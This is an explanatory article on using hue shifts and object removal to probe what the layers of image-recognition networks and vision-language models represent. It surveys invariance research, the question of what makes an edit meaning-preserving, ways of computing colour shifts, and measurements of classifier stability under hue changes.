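# Hue shifts and object removal as tests of what a neural network's layers represent

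## The test and the ideas behind it

An image-recognition network turns a picture into an answer through a long series of intermediate calculations. One way to study those calculations is to edit the picture and see which of them change. Some edits should change the answer and others should not. Tracking the effects of both kinds through the network gives researchers some evidence about which information from the picture is kept or dropped at each stage.

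A researcher makes two copies of a photograph of a kitchen with a red mug on the counter. In the first copy, she rotates every colour by 10 degrees around the colour wheel, which is called a hue shift. A full turn is 360 degrees, so the mug turns only slightly more orange. In the second, she deletes the mug and fills the gap with more counter, which is called an object removal. A list of the objects in the room would be the same for the original and the recoloured copy, but one item shorter for the copy without the mug.

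Pixel by pixel, though, the hue shift may well be the bigger edit, because it alters nearly everything in the frame that has any colour, while the removal alters only the small patch where the mug stood. Somewhere between input and output, a network that names objects has to treat the removal as the bigger change, and the test can help find where, or whether, it does.

### Networks, layers and activations

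A neural network consists of many simple units in successive layers. In the standard arrangement that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the network's error on a large set of examples, and the weights then stay fixed. The numbers that a layer outputs for one input are its activations, and they vary from picture to picture. The hue-shifted kitchen produces slightly different activations from the original kitchen. Propagation is the passage of that difference from one layer to the next.

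The meaning of the activations depends on the network's design. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to arrangements of edges, then to parts of objects, then to whole objects. In the network described in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the first layer applied 96 filters to a 224-by-224-pixel image and, after downsampling, output 96 maps of 55 by 55, about 290,000 activations. The fifth layer output 9,216. Near the input, removing the mug can affect only the units whose filters overlap it, but the affected region widens with every layer.

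A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. An image of height h and width w, cut into patches of side p, yields hw/p² patches (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), or 196 for a 224-pixel square image and 16-pixel patches. The original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), adds one class token that belongs to no patch. The class token collects information from all the others, and the network computes its answer from that token's final state.

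Tokens exchange information through attention, which gives each token a weighted mixture of the others, near or far. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that some of this exchange covers long distances even in the lowest layers. Removing the mug can therefore change the tokens on the far side of the kitchen within the first few layers. They also found that a transformer's lower and higher layers resemble each other much more than those of a convolutional network do. Much of this resemblance comes from skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so carry much of the signal upward unchanged.

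Researchers disagree somewhat about whether final-layer tokens still correspond to places in the picture. Raghu and colleagues found that these tokens still resembled their own patches most. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, concluded that every layer keeps spatial information except the last, which most likely discards it. *Beyond Compression* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that large transformers can also develop a few tokens with unusually large values, which gather information about the whole image and hold less about their own patch. Researchers therefore have to state which tokens they recorded, because a difference that has vanished from the class token may survive in the token for the part of the counter where the mug stood.

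A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, to a language model so that users can ask questions about an image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common layout. The encoder processes the image, a small connecting network combines each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, and the language model processes those tokens along with the question. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares Qwen3-VL with the older LLaVA-1.5, which connects the encoder directly to the language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from several depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

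A colour edit can therefore reach the language model by more than one route, and some routes affect its answers more than others. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, changed one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the recoloured version through some entrances and the original through the rest, and asked the model for the object's colour. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the main entrance changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and recolouring at the deeper entrances changed none. In DeepStack, the earlier model that inspired Qwen3-VL's deeper entrances, recolouring changed 5% of the answers at the main entrance and 63% at the deeper ones. A colour change can evidently reach the language model's layers without affecting its answer.

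### The steps and the simple prediction

The test itself takes four steps.

1. Choose a task with a correct answer. For the kitchen, the task is to name the objects in the picture.
2. Make two edits, one that leaves the correct answer unchanged (a meaning-preserving edit) and one that alters it (a meaning-changing edit).
3. Run the original and both copies through the network and save the activations at every layer.
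4. At each layer, compare each copy's activations with the original's. A convenient measure is the relative change, the distance between the two sets of activations divided by the typical distance between unrelated images at that layer.

This gives two curves, one for the hue shift and one for the removal, each running from the first layer to the last.

The task has to be specified first because it determines whether an edit changes the meaning of the image. If the task were to identify the mug's exact shade, the hue shift would change the correct answer. Removing the mug would not change the answer if the network gave the whole scene a single label, "kitchen". The example therefore requires a network that names the objects in the scene, including the mug.

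For that network, the hue curve should shrink with depth, and the removal curve should persist to the output. The idea behind this prediction appears in a talk by LeCun (2009), who described representations as increasingly invariant towards the upper layers, where invariance means that a layer's output stays the same when the input undergoes some transformation. LeCun and colleagues later wrote that higher layers amplify whatever helps to tell categories apart and suppress the variation that does not. Their example is a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds have nearly the same ones. A classifier has to put both Samoyeds in one category and the wolf in another despite this.

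This prediction is only a reasonable guess, and later sections compare it with experiments. There was already reason for caution in 2015, when *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* reported that the colour of a recoloured apple could be recovered from the last layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

Removing an object helps researchers interpret a hue curve that falls nearly to zero. On its own, such a curve could mean that the network has learned to ignore small colour changes, or that the layer is insensitive and barely responds to anything. If the same layer still responds strongly when the mug is removed, insensitivity is a poor explanation.

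### Where the test comes from

The test has no single origin and no settled name. It combines several lines of work, whose authors mostly had other purposes in mind.

The worry about insensitivity already shapes the method of Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They wanted to know whether deeper layers respond more steadily when an image moves or turns. Steadiness alone is worthless, since a unit that is always on is perfectly steady, so they scored each unit with a ratio. They set a threshold for the unit so that random inputs would push it over the threshold, or make it "fire", about 1% of the time. Then they took the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The score is

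S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires and G is the share of random inputs on which it fires. A unit that fires at everything scores 1. A unit that fires on 1% of random inputs, and on every transformed version of its strongest inputs, scores 100.

The transformations came from striped patterns, which could be shifted and rotated exactly, and from video. At sixty frames a second, the five frames before and after a given frame show small, natural changes to it.

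Depth increased invariance less than one might expect. Stacked autoencoders, which learn without labels by reconstructing their own input, one layer after another, became slightly more invariant over three layers. The increase held up when Goodfellow and colleagues retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, but it was smaller than the gain from choosing good training constraints for a single layer. The deeper networks were also slightly less tolerant of shifts, though more tolerant of rotation. A convolutional deep belief network improved much more with depth. Between its first and second layers, the video score rose from 15.2 to 23.0 for shifts and from 10.7 to 19.3 for objects turning in depth, although some tolerance to shifts was built into its design. All these networks were tiny by later standards, and none had learned to name objects. Still, their behaviour doesn't suggest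 that adding layers is enough to make the hue curve fall.

Zeiler and Fergus used a test closer to the present one, on a classifier trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They shifted five images vertically, rescaled them and rotated them, by varying amounts. At layers 1 and 7, they computed the Euclidean distance (straight-line distance, extended to long lists of numbers) between the activations for each original image and its transformed versions. They also recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.

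Small transformations changed layer 1 greatly and layer 7 much less. The change at layer 7 grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or rescaling. The output was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

This matches the falling curve in the simple prediction, in a working classifier, though for geometric changes rather than colour changes. The evidence is thin because it covers only five images and two layers. Comparing the layers by raw distance is also rough, since that distance depends partly on how many activations a layer has and how large they are. Rotation complicates the result because it changed the output even though a tilted dog is still a dog. An edit that preserves the correct answer can therefore still change the network's answer.

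The same paper includes an early form of object removal. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct label and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the intact picture. Covering the face of a Pomeranian reduced both. With the face hidden and a nearby ball still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". But in a photograph with several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces while the probability of the correct label depended on the dog, so anyone tracking only that map would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the label depended on.

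They also compared activations before and after covering part of an image, which is close to the removal half of the test. In five photographs of dogs, they masked the same part of the face, subtracted the masked activations from the original ones, and checked whether the signs of the differences agreed across dogs. At layer 5, the disagreement score was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random patches, so masking an eye or the nose changed the activations in a somewhat consistent direction. At layer 7, the gap was much smaller (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). They suggested that this may be because the upper layers discriminate between breeds.

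In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) replaced the grey square with plausible pixels sampled to fit the surroundings, and extended the analysis to hidden layers. Research on adversarial attacks, which are small edits designed to fool a network, provided a way to trace how a change spreads through the layers. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) followed one altered pixel through a network and found that the disturbance spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's feature map. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) built Perturber, a web tool that lets a user shift the hue of a scene with a slider and watch the activations of chosen hidden units change. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) combined edits of single objects and attributes with activation patching. They copied activations from the run on the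 original image into the run on the edited one to see at which layers this restored the right answer.

The closest recent work to the paired test is *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, by He, Trott and Khosla (2025). They edited photographs by turning them grey, rotating them by 15 degrees, deleting all the foreground objects, or deleting all the background. Then they measured how well a vision transformer's activations predicted those of a language model given a caption of the same picture, and the reverse. Greyscale made no significant difference in either direction, while deleting the foreground objects sharply weakened the match. However, they measured agreement between two models, which can stay steady even when the activations change considerably. Deleting every foreground object is also a far larger edit than removing one mug from a counter.

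## When an edit preserves meaning

Whether an edit changes a picture's meaning depends on the task, as the kitchen example showed, and on the picture. A researcher who misjudges either may count a layer's insensitivity to the edit as a strength when the layer should have responded to it.

The same problem arose in research on attacks against translation systems, in which someone changes a word or two of a sentence to make the translation go badly wrong. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, pointed out that a ruined translation is a fault only if the altered sentence keeps the original's meaning. If the attacker turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", the translation should change. They found that most earlier work had ignored this condition.

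For pictures, the definition needs an input x, an edit e and a task T. Write A(x) for the correct answer to T on the picture x. The edit preserves meaning when

A(e(x)) = A(x)

and changes meaning when the two answers differ.

The correct answer has to be the one that a competent viewer would give from the picture alone. If it depended on the real kitchen, where the mug is still present after the edit, no edit would change the correct answer. Some edited pictures have no correct answer, for instance when a botched removal leaves a smear that could be a mug or a shadow, so they belong on neither the hue curve nor the removal curve. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use a "garbage class" for inputs that people cannot label.

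### Small changes

The size of the change to an image's pixels is not enough to tell whether an edit preserves meaning, because a hue shift and an object removal can change the pixels by the same amount. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance between the two images, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A 224-pixel square image has 150,528 such values, three per pixel. If a hue shift changes each of them by 0.05, which is roughly what 10 degrees does to a fairly colourful photograph, the distance is √(150,528 × 0.05²), or about 19.4. If removing the mug changes only 1% of the values, by 0.5 each, the distance is √(1,505 × 0.5²), also about 19.4.

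Tramèr and colleagues edited two copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one, they replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple, which put the copy at a distance of 19 from the original. In the other, they added random noise that people cannot see, at the same distance. No threshold on distance can separate these two edits. With handwritten digits, an edit that changes the meaning can be very small. Changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

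Results with random noise suggest that there might still be some distance below which every edit is safe, at least for people. People naming animals in photographs had an error rate of 11.6% on clean images and 13.4% on images with random noise at a distance of 30, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of a paper by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. The preprint, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), describes their search of the same range for changes that do matter.

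The researchers searched with robustified networks, whose training included images altered to cause wrong answers. Starting from a photograph of a dog, for example, a search procedure adjusted the pixels within the distance limit until the network's answer moved away from "dog", or towards another animal the researchers had picked. People then saw the result for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals. At a distance of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer named the original animal. When the search targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size had almost no effect on people when they came from a standard network or from blending in a real photograph of the target animal.

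The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size. Gaziv and colleagues note on their project page that attacks on networks typically stay at a distance of 3 or less, while the median distance between two natural photographs is about 130. A distance of 30 is therefore small only compared with the distance between photographs. People see the changes, as a different animal. Looking longer doesn't help much, since at a distance of 20 the effect held up at viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes, of a kind a viewer might dismiss as a flaw in the image, also influence people.

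### Invisible changes and ignored changes

Whether people can see an edit does not determine whether it changes the answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separate indistinguishable changes, which a person cannot detect even by comparison with the original, from content-preserving changes, which can be as obvious as the attacker likes so long as the content survives. Their example is a pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, where the pirate crops the picture or films a television screen to get past an automatic filter. Every viewer can see that the picture has been altered, but the stream still shows the same match.

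Whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the task. If the task is to name the objects in a picture of a kitchen, a 90-degree hue shift changes the colours but not the correct answer. Even a one-degree shift, too small for anyone to see, can change the answer if the task is to give the exact colour value of one pixel.

The network's own answer is yet another thing. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure by setting it against the correct answer:

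| | Network's answer stays the same | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | No fault | Too sensitive |
| Correct answer changes | Too invariant | No fault, if the new answer is right |

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns the top right cell. To study the bottom left, Tramèr and colleagues altered a few pixels in handwritten digits and had people label the results. When people read an altered digit differently, an ordinary network matched their new label 80% of the time. Five networks trained to be stable under small changes matched it only 27 to 58% of the time, because that training had also made them stable under changes that altered which digit people saw.

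### Hard cases

Whether a hue shift preserves the meaning of a photograph of a red traffic light depends on the task. A shift of almost any size preserves the answer if the task is to list the objects. If the task is to say whether a car may go, a 10-degree shift is fine because a slightly orange red is still red, but a 120-degree shift turns the lamp green. The lit lamp is still the top one, which means stop in an ordinary vertical signal. Color and position now conflict, so sensible judges could disagree about the answer, and it is better to leave the picture out than to force it into a category.

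It is harder to tell whether a hue shift preserves meaning when the object is a fruit. Shifting a ripe yellow banana perhaps 30 degrees towards green makes it look unripe, which changes the answer to "is it ripe?". The same shift in the other direction makes the banana orange, a colour that bananas don't have, and the question may no longer have an answer. If the shift covers the whole photograph instead of just the banana, a viewer may attribute the change to the lighting and answer as if the banana were still yellow. A hue shift can also change which fruit people think they see, because colour is a large part of how they tell a lemon from a lime.

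For the question "what colour is the mug?", whether a hue shift preserves meaning depends on how finely the answers divide the colour wheel and on the mug's original hue. Suppose that judges accept "red" up to 15 degrees and say "orange" after that. A 10-degree shift moves a mug at 0 degrees to 10, which is still red, but it moves a mug at 8 degrees to 18, which is orange. The shift doesn't change a pure grey mug, which has no hue to rotate.

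Removing the mug changes the answer to "how many things are on the counter?" but not to "what colour is the kettle?".

Rotating an image usually doesn't change the answer to questions about what is in the room, but it can change the answer to questions about left and right, depending on the angle and the layout. Turning the picture upside down swaps left and right. A 15-degree turn normally doesn't, but it can when one object is almost directly above another. If a mug stands on a shelf above a kettle and slightly to its right, so that the line between them is 80 degrees from the horizontal, a 15-degree anticlockwise turn puts the mug on the left. A viewer who tilts her head to straighten the room will still see the mug on the right, so the task has to specify whether "left" is relative to the image frame or to the scene.

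### Eighteen harmless steps

Shifting the red mug's hue by 10 degrees makes no difference that anyone would object to, but eighteen such shifts total 180 degrees and turn the mug cyan. Eighteen more would make it red again, so neither the size of each shift nor the number of shifts shows how much damage the edits have done.

A series of hue shifts that turns a mug cyan doesn't affect the answer when the task is to name objects, since a cyan mug is still a mug. There seems to be a puzzle when the task is to name the colour, because each shift preserved the answer, so the whole series should have too, yet the colour has changed.

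By the definition, if each of the eighteen shifts preserved meaning, the full shift would too, because A(x₀) = A(x₁) = … = A(x₁₈). The answer changed from "red" to "cyan", so at least one shift must have changed it, and the claim that all eighteen were harmless was false. The mistake came from comparing each copy only with the one just before it. Neighbouring copies look alike because their hues differ by only 10 degrees, but over eighteen shifts the difference can grow to 180 degrees.

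Finding the step at which the label changes is harder, because people don't draw a sharp line between red and orange. As the hue moves, the share of judges who say "red" falls gradually. A researcher can set a threshold, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they counted a digit as relabelled only if at least 70% of their judges agreed on the same new label. Of 100 digits with a few altered pixels, 55 met that threshold, and another 34 kept their old label by the same 70% standard. The judges reached no consensus on others, which is the right result for a mug halfway between red and orange.

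Researchers therefore have to compare every edited copy with the original at the full size of the shift, because a 20-degree hue shift can change an image's meaning even if a 10-degree shift does not. They also have to compare the final image from an automatic search for damaging edits with the original, because the search makes many small adjustments, each of which would pass inspection on its own.

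### Ways of deciding

Nobody can look up A(x) directly, so researchers use a substitute.

The easiest way to label an edited picture is to reuse the original's label from the dataset. This assumes that the edit preserved the picture's meaning, which is what needs checking. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that came with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on handwritten digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 digits altered within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the original labels were wrong for many of the altered digits.

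Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, also began by assuming that small changes keep the label, but they then checked this. They used an image generator to adjust shapes, colours and textures until a classifier gave a wrong answer chosen in advance. A person who did not know the purpose of the study judged whether the original label still held, and the researchers dropped the pictures where it did not. One example shows why the check was needed. The classifier's answer changed from "mountain tent" to "Norwich terrier" after the picture had acquired a "suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation". Using a single labeller keeps the standard consistent but does not show how much people would have disagreed.

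Human judges can disagree a lot. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits near the boundaries where classifiers switch from one answer to another, and collected judgements from 246 people on nearly 20,000 of them. People clearly disagreed on more than half of the images. Some of this disagreement came from lasting differences between individuals. A model tuned to one participant's answers predicted that person's other answers about 5 percentage points better than a model tuned to the whole group, and individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246. Hiring more judges will not remove that kind of disagreement. However, the researchers designed these images to divide people, and most edited kitchen images should be easier to judge.

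Human answers also depend on how the researcher asks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reported that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on details of the experiment, such as the answer options, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for them. Limited options could also have affected the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, where participants had to choose among nine animals and couldn't answer "a dog, but a strange one". But this can't explain the whole result, because image changes generated with standard networks had almost no effect with the same nine options.

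A language model is a much cheaper judge, but it makes its own mistakes. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the questions that rotating an image would affect. Its list included a question about whether a woman has her right arm outstretched, though rotating the image doesn't change which arm is her right one. A judge that works from the question alone also can't detect when a particular picture is an awkward case, like the mug above the kettle. If the judge and the tested network learned from similar data, they may fail on the same cases.

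Formulas can replace judges. For colour, CIEDE2000 and similar formulas estimate how different two colours look to a typical person. They improve on raw hue angles, since a 10-degree shift is much more noticeable in some parts of the colour wheel than in others. But they measure how visible a change is, not whether it preserves meaning. A barely visible shift can change a mug from red to orange, and even a very large shift doesn't change the fact that the object is a mug.

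A better distance formula would not remove the difficulty. If a distance always put pictures with the same correct answer closer together than pictures with different ones, someone could keep one labelled example of each category and label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as solving the task perfectly, and a perfect solution would make the network unnecessary.

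An imperfect formula can still be useful if researchers report it alongside the damage. Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the gold standard for sentences, and had people rate similarity of meaning from 0 to 5. Because such ratings are slow and expensive, they looked for an automatic substitute, and the best of three was a score based on shared sequences of characters. They then count an attack as successful when

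s + d > 1

where s is the similarity between the original and altered sentences, from 0 to 1, and d is the proportional drop in the quality of the translation. In words, the attack has to damage the translation more than it damaged the sentence. Their French-to-English results for one older network show the effect of this. Replacing words without restriction gave s = 0.743 and d = 0.256, which adds up to 0.999. Scrambling letters within a word, so that "pourquoi" became "puorquoi", gave 0.866 and 0.236, or 1.102. The unrestricted attack did more harm to the translation and still just failed the test, because it had also done more harm to the meaning of the sentence.

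The remaining substitute for A is the tested network's own output, f(x). The researcher calls an edit harmless if f is the same before and after it. This is circular if she wants to find the network's errors. An oversensitive error is an edit that changes f but not A. With f in place of A, it would have to be an edit that changes f and also leaves f the same, which is impossible. The test therefore finds no oversensitive errors in any network, and it finds no overly invariant errors for the same reason.

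Keeping only the hue shifts that leave the output unchanged would also bias the activation test. Those shifts tend to be the ones whose effect has faded by the last layer, so the hue curve would fall partly because of how the researcher chose the edits.

A milder use of the network's output, which Dunn and colleagues mention, is to take the classifier's answer for the unedited picture as the starting label. This fails only where the classifier got that picture wrong. The output is also the right thing to examine if the aim is to map the network's own categories, for example to find where it stops labeling things red.

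### Relevant and irrelevant objects

In visual question answering, a network answers questions about pictures. The datasets contain hundreds of thousands of questions, too many for anyone to inspect every edit by hand, so researchers have written rules to determine which objects a question depends on.

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) wanted to test whether removing irrelevant objects from a picture changed the answer. They counted an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. The pictures came with outlines for 80 kinds of object, so they matched everyday words to those kinds ("biker", "she" and "kid" all count as "person"). Any object in the picture that the question and answer didn't mention was a candidate for removal. If the question was about the colour of a surfboard, for example, they could remove the surfer.

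Further conditions guarded against side effects of the removal. The largest instance of the object had to cover less than 10% of the image, since bigger holes were hard to fill convincingly, and the object could overlap only slightly with anything the question mentioned. All ten of the dataset's human annotators also had to have given the same answer to the question, which avoids many borderline cases.

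They used counting questions to test the removal of relevant objects. If the picture shows n dogs and the question is how many there are, removing one should lower the answer to n − 1. This is a stronger test than checking only that the answer changes, because the rule also gives the new correct answer.

Three networks of the time changed their answers after 6.5 to 17.9% of the removals of irrelevant objects. In 78 to 81% of cases on the counting questions, they failed to lower their answer by one. The size of the removed object made little difference. In the simplest network, removing an irrelevant object turned a right answer into a wrong one about 7% of the time when the object covered less than 1% of the picture, and 8.7% of the time when it covered 9 to 10%.

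The reliability of the first of those results depends on the rule for deciding which objects are irrelevant, and that rule can fail. If the question about the kitchen with the red mug is "Is there anything on the counter?", neither the question nor the answer "yes" mentions a mug. The rule therefore treats the mug as irrelevant, but removing it may change the answer to "no". An unmentioned object can also be evidence for the answer. In one of their pictures, removing the ball from a sports field led all three networks to answer "tennis". The field and the players still showed that the game was soccer, so the correct answer had not changed, but the picture contained less evidence for it.

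Agarwal and colleagues had three people check 4,960 of the edited pictures, all from cases where at least one network had changed its answer. This was sensible because faulty edits are most likely to turn up there. Each person accepted the original answer for 95 to 98% of the pictures, and all three accepted it for 91%. At least one person rejected it for about 4%, and at least one found about 6% ambiguous. So the rule is crude but mostly works, and bad edits can explain only a small part of the changed answers.

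*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022), a suite of consistency tests for question answering, takes the opposite approach. It keeps the boxes around the objects named in the question and obscures everything else by blurring it, painting it over with an average colour or cropping it away. When the question is about something absent from the picture, it keeps one or two random boxes, on the reasoning that if there is no cat in the whole image, there is none in any part of it. That is true, but the remaining boxes give much less evidence that the whole image has no cat.

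They also gave a sample of the pairs to people, five per question, and took the majority answer. People gave the same answer before and after the obscuring in 89% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, since rewording a question without changing the picture also changed 3.4% of human answers. The rest suggests that the hidden background was more relevant than the rule assumed. The six networks kept their answers in 79 to 84% of pairs, which looks better when compared with the human 89% than with a target of 100%.

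## Hue shifts

Recolouring the kitchen photograph takes a few lines of code, but the usual method also changes the picture's brightness. If a layer responds differently to the recoloured copy, it may be responding partly to the change in brightness.

### Computing the shift

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue (RGB). The hue-saturation-value (HSV) model describes each pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240), its saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and its value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). To shift the hue, a program converts every pixel to HSV, adds the same angle to every hue, subtracts 360 from any result above 360, and converts the pixels back to RGB.

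Take a pixel from the red mug, RGB (200, 60, 40). Its largest channel is 200 and its smallest is 40, so the spread between them, C, is 160. When red is the largest channel, the hue is

h = 60 × (G − B) / C = 60 × 20 / 160 = 7.5 degrees

A 10-degree shift makes that 17.5. Between 0 and 60 degrees, red stays at the maximum, blue stays at the minimum, and only green moves:

G = 40 + 160 × 17.5 / 60 ≈ 87

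The new pixel is (200, 87, 40), a slightly more orange red. It is also brighter. A common estimate of brightness, called luma, is

0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

and it rises from about 88 to 107, by more than a fifth. Shifting the pixel 10 degrees the other way lowers it to about 74. HSV holds the "value" fixed throughout, but that is only the largest channel, and a yellow and a blue with the same value differ enormously in brightness.

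Within each sixth of the wheel, only one channel changes, and a shift of θ degrees changes it by Cθ/60. The effect on brightness depends on which channel changes. For a pixel with a spread C of 160, a 10-degree shift changes luma by about 19 between red and yellow, where green changes, but by only 2 between green and cyan, where blue changes. A shift toward yellow would make a kitchen full of wood and warm light brighter overall, because its colors lie mostly between red and yellow.

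Grey pixels stay the same because they have no spread, and a beige pixel with a spread of 16 changes by less than 3, compared with 27 for the mug pixel. The same angle therefore changes a colourful picture much more than a drab one. A researcher who compares pictures by angle alone may find that the shift affects the network more on colourful pictures simply because the input changed more.

### Separating colour from brightness

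Perceptual colour spaces give more control. CIELAB, the best known, describes a colour by its lightness, from 0 to 100, and by two coordinates, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. Rotating those two coordinates around the grey point changes the hue and leaves the lightness alone. A third method, which Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, build into a network's filters, rotates RGB values around the line from black to white. This keeps the average of the three channels fixed. At 10 degrees, the three methods turn the mug pixel into three different colours:

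| Method | RGB | Luma | CIELAB lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | (200, 60, 40) | 88 | 46.5 |
| HSV shift | (200, 87, 40) | 107 | 50.9 |
| Rotation around the black-white line | (196, 77, 27) | 99 | 48.4 |
| Rotation in CIELAB | (191, 71, 19) | 93 | 46.5 |

Luma still changes slightly in the last row because it is an approximation computed from the stored numbers rather than from the light they produce.

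The better-controlled methods produce some colours that a screen can't display. Rotating pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 10 degrees around the black-white line gives a blue channel of −24. The program has to clip that value to zero, so shifting back no longer restores the original red.

People do not perceive equal rotations in hue as equal changes, and networks do not respond to them equally even when lightness is held constant. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested about 50 image encoders on flat patches of colour at constant luminance. Activations changed faster in some directions of colour than in others, and the pattern varied with the starting hue.

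Their main result is harder to use. Around each of 18 reference colours they sampled 500 others, half of which people cannot tell from the reference. They then checked whether the 250 colours closest to the reference in an encoder's activations were those same 250. The best encoder scored about 0.22, where 1 is perfect overlap. But picking 250 of the 500 at random should score about 0.33, because 125 of the 375 colours in either set would be in both. Scores below chance suggest a problem with the measure at least as much as with the encoders.

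Control edits can show how much of a response comes from brightness. The simplest is to convert the original and the shifted copy to greyscale and run both through the network. The two grey pictures differ only in brightness, so if a layer's response changes almost as much between them as between the coloured pictures, the hue curve at that layer mostly reflects brightness. Another control is to vary brightness at random so that it carries no information about hue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* used HSV hues to find where a network divides the colour wheel into categories, then repeated the experiment with this control. The categories remained, though their borders moved slightly.

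Removing colour altogether presents the same difficulty, because brightness can reveal colour (yellow things tend to be light). Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, therefore convert pictures to greyscale and then spread each picture's brightness values out evenly. They tested the method on photographs of objects in false colours, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. After the treatment, the probes identified the false colour barely more often than always guessing the most common one would.

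### What hue shifts do to a classifier's answers

The most systematic measurements on older networks come from Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023), in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*. They tested five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They used the HSV method to shift the hues of 50,000 test photographs in steps of 10 degrees around the full colour wheel.

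| Network | Accuracy, unedited | Average, shifts up to 30° | Average, all shifts | Relative drop, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 50.1% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 22.9% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 66.2% | 54.8% | 21.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.1% | 74.7% | 66.1% | 14.3% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 78.2% | 71.3% | 11.3% |

Mertens and colleagues write that the share of pictures on which AlexNet kept its original answer fell roughly in a straight line until the hue shift reached about 80 degrees, then levelled off. They also write that the largest drops come within 30 degrees, but on a straight line the first 30 degrees would account for only three-eighths of the fall.

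Even small hue shifts, of 10 to 30 degrees, changed AlexNet's answer on an average of 28% of the pictures and ResNet50's on 9%. Answers that were wrong before the shift were much less stable than correct ones. ResNet50 kept 95% of its correct answers at these shifts but only 74% of its wrong ones.

It is less clear what makes one network more sensitive than another. Accuracy on unedited pictures predicts the drop better than model size does. Mertens and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive, but VGG16 has the most weights of the five and the second-largest drop. They also attribute the sensitivity to architecture rather than training data. AlexNet's results seem to support this, since it kept 43 to 45% of its answers whether it was trained on ImageNet, photographs of scenes, or ImageNet pictures redone in other visual styles. ResNet50's results fit poorly, since it kept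 80% of its answers after training on ordinary ImageNet but 63% after training on the restyled pictures.

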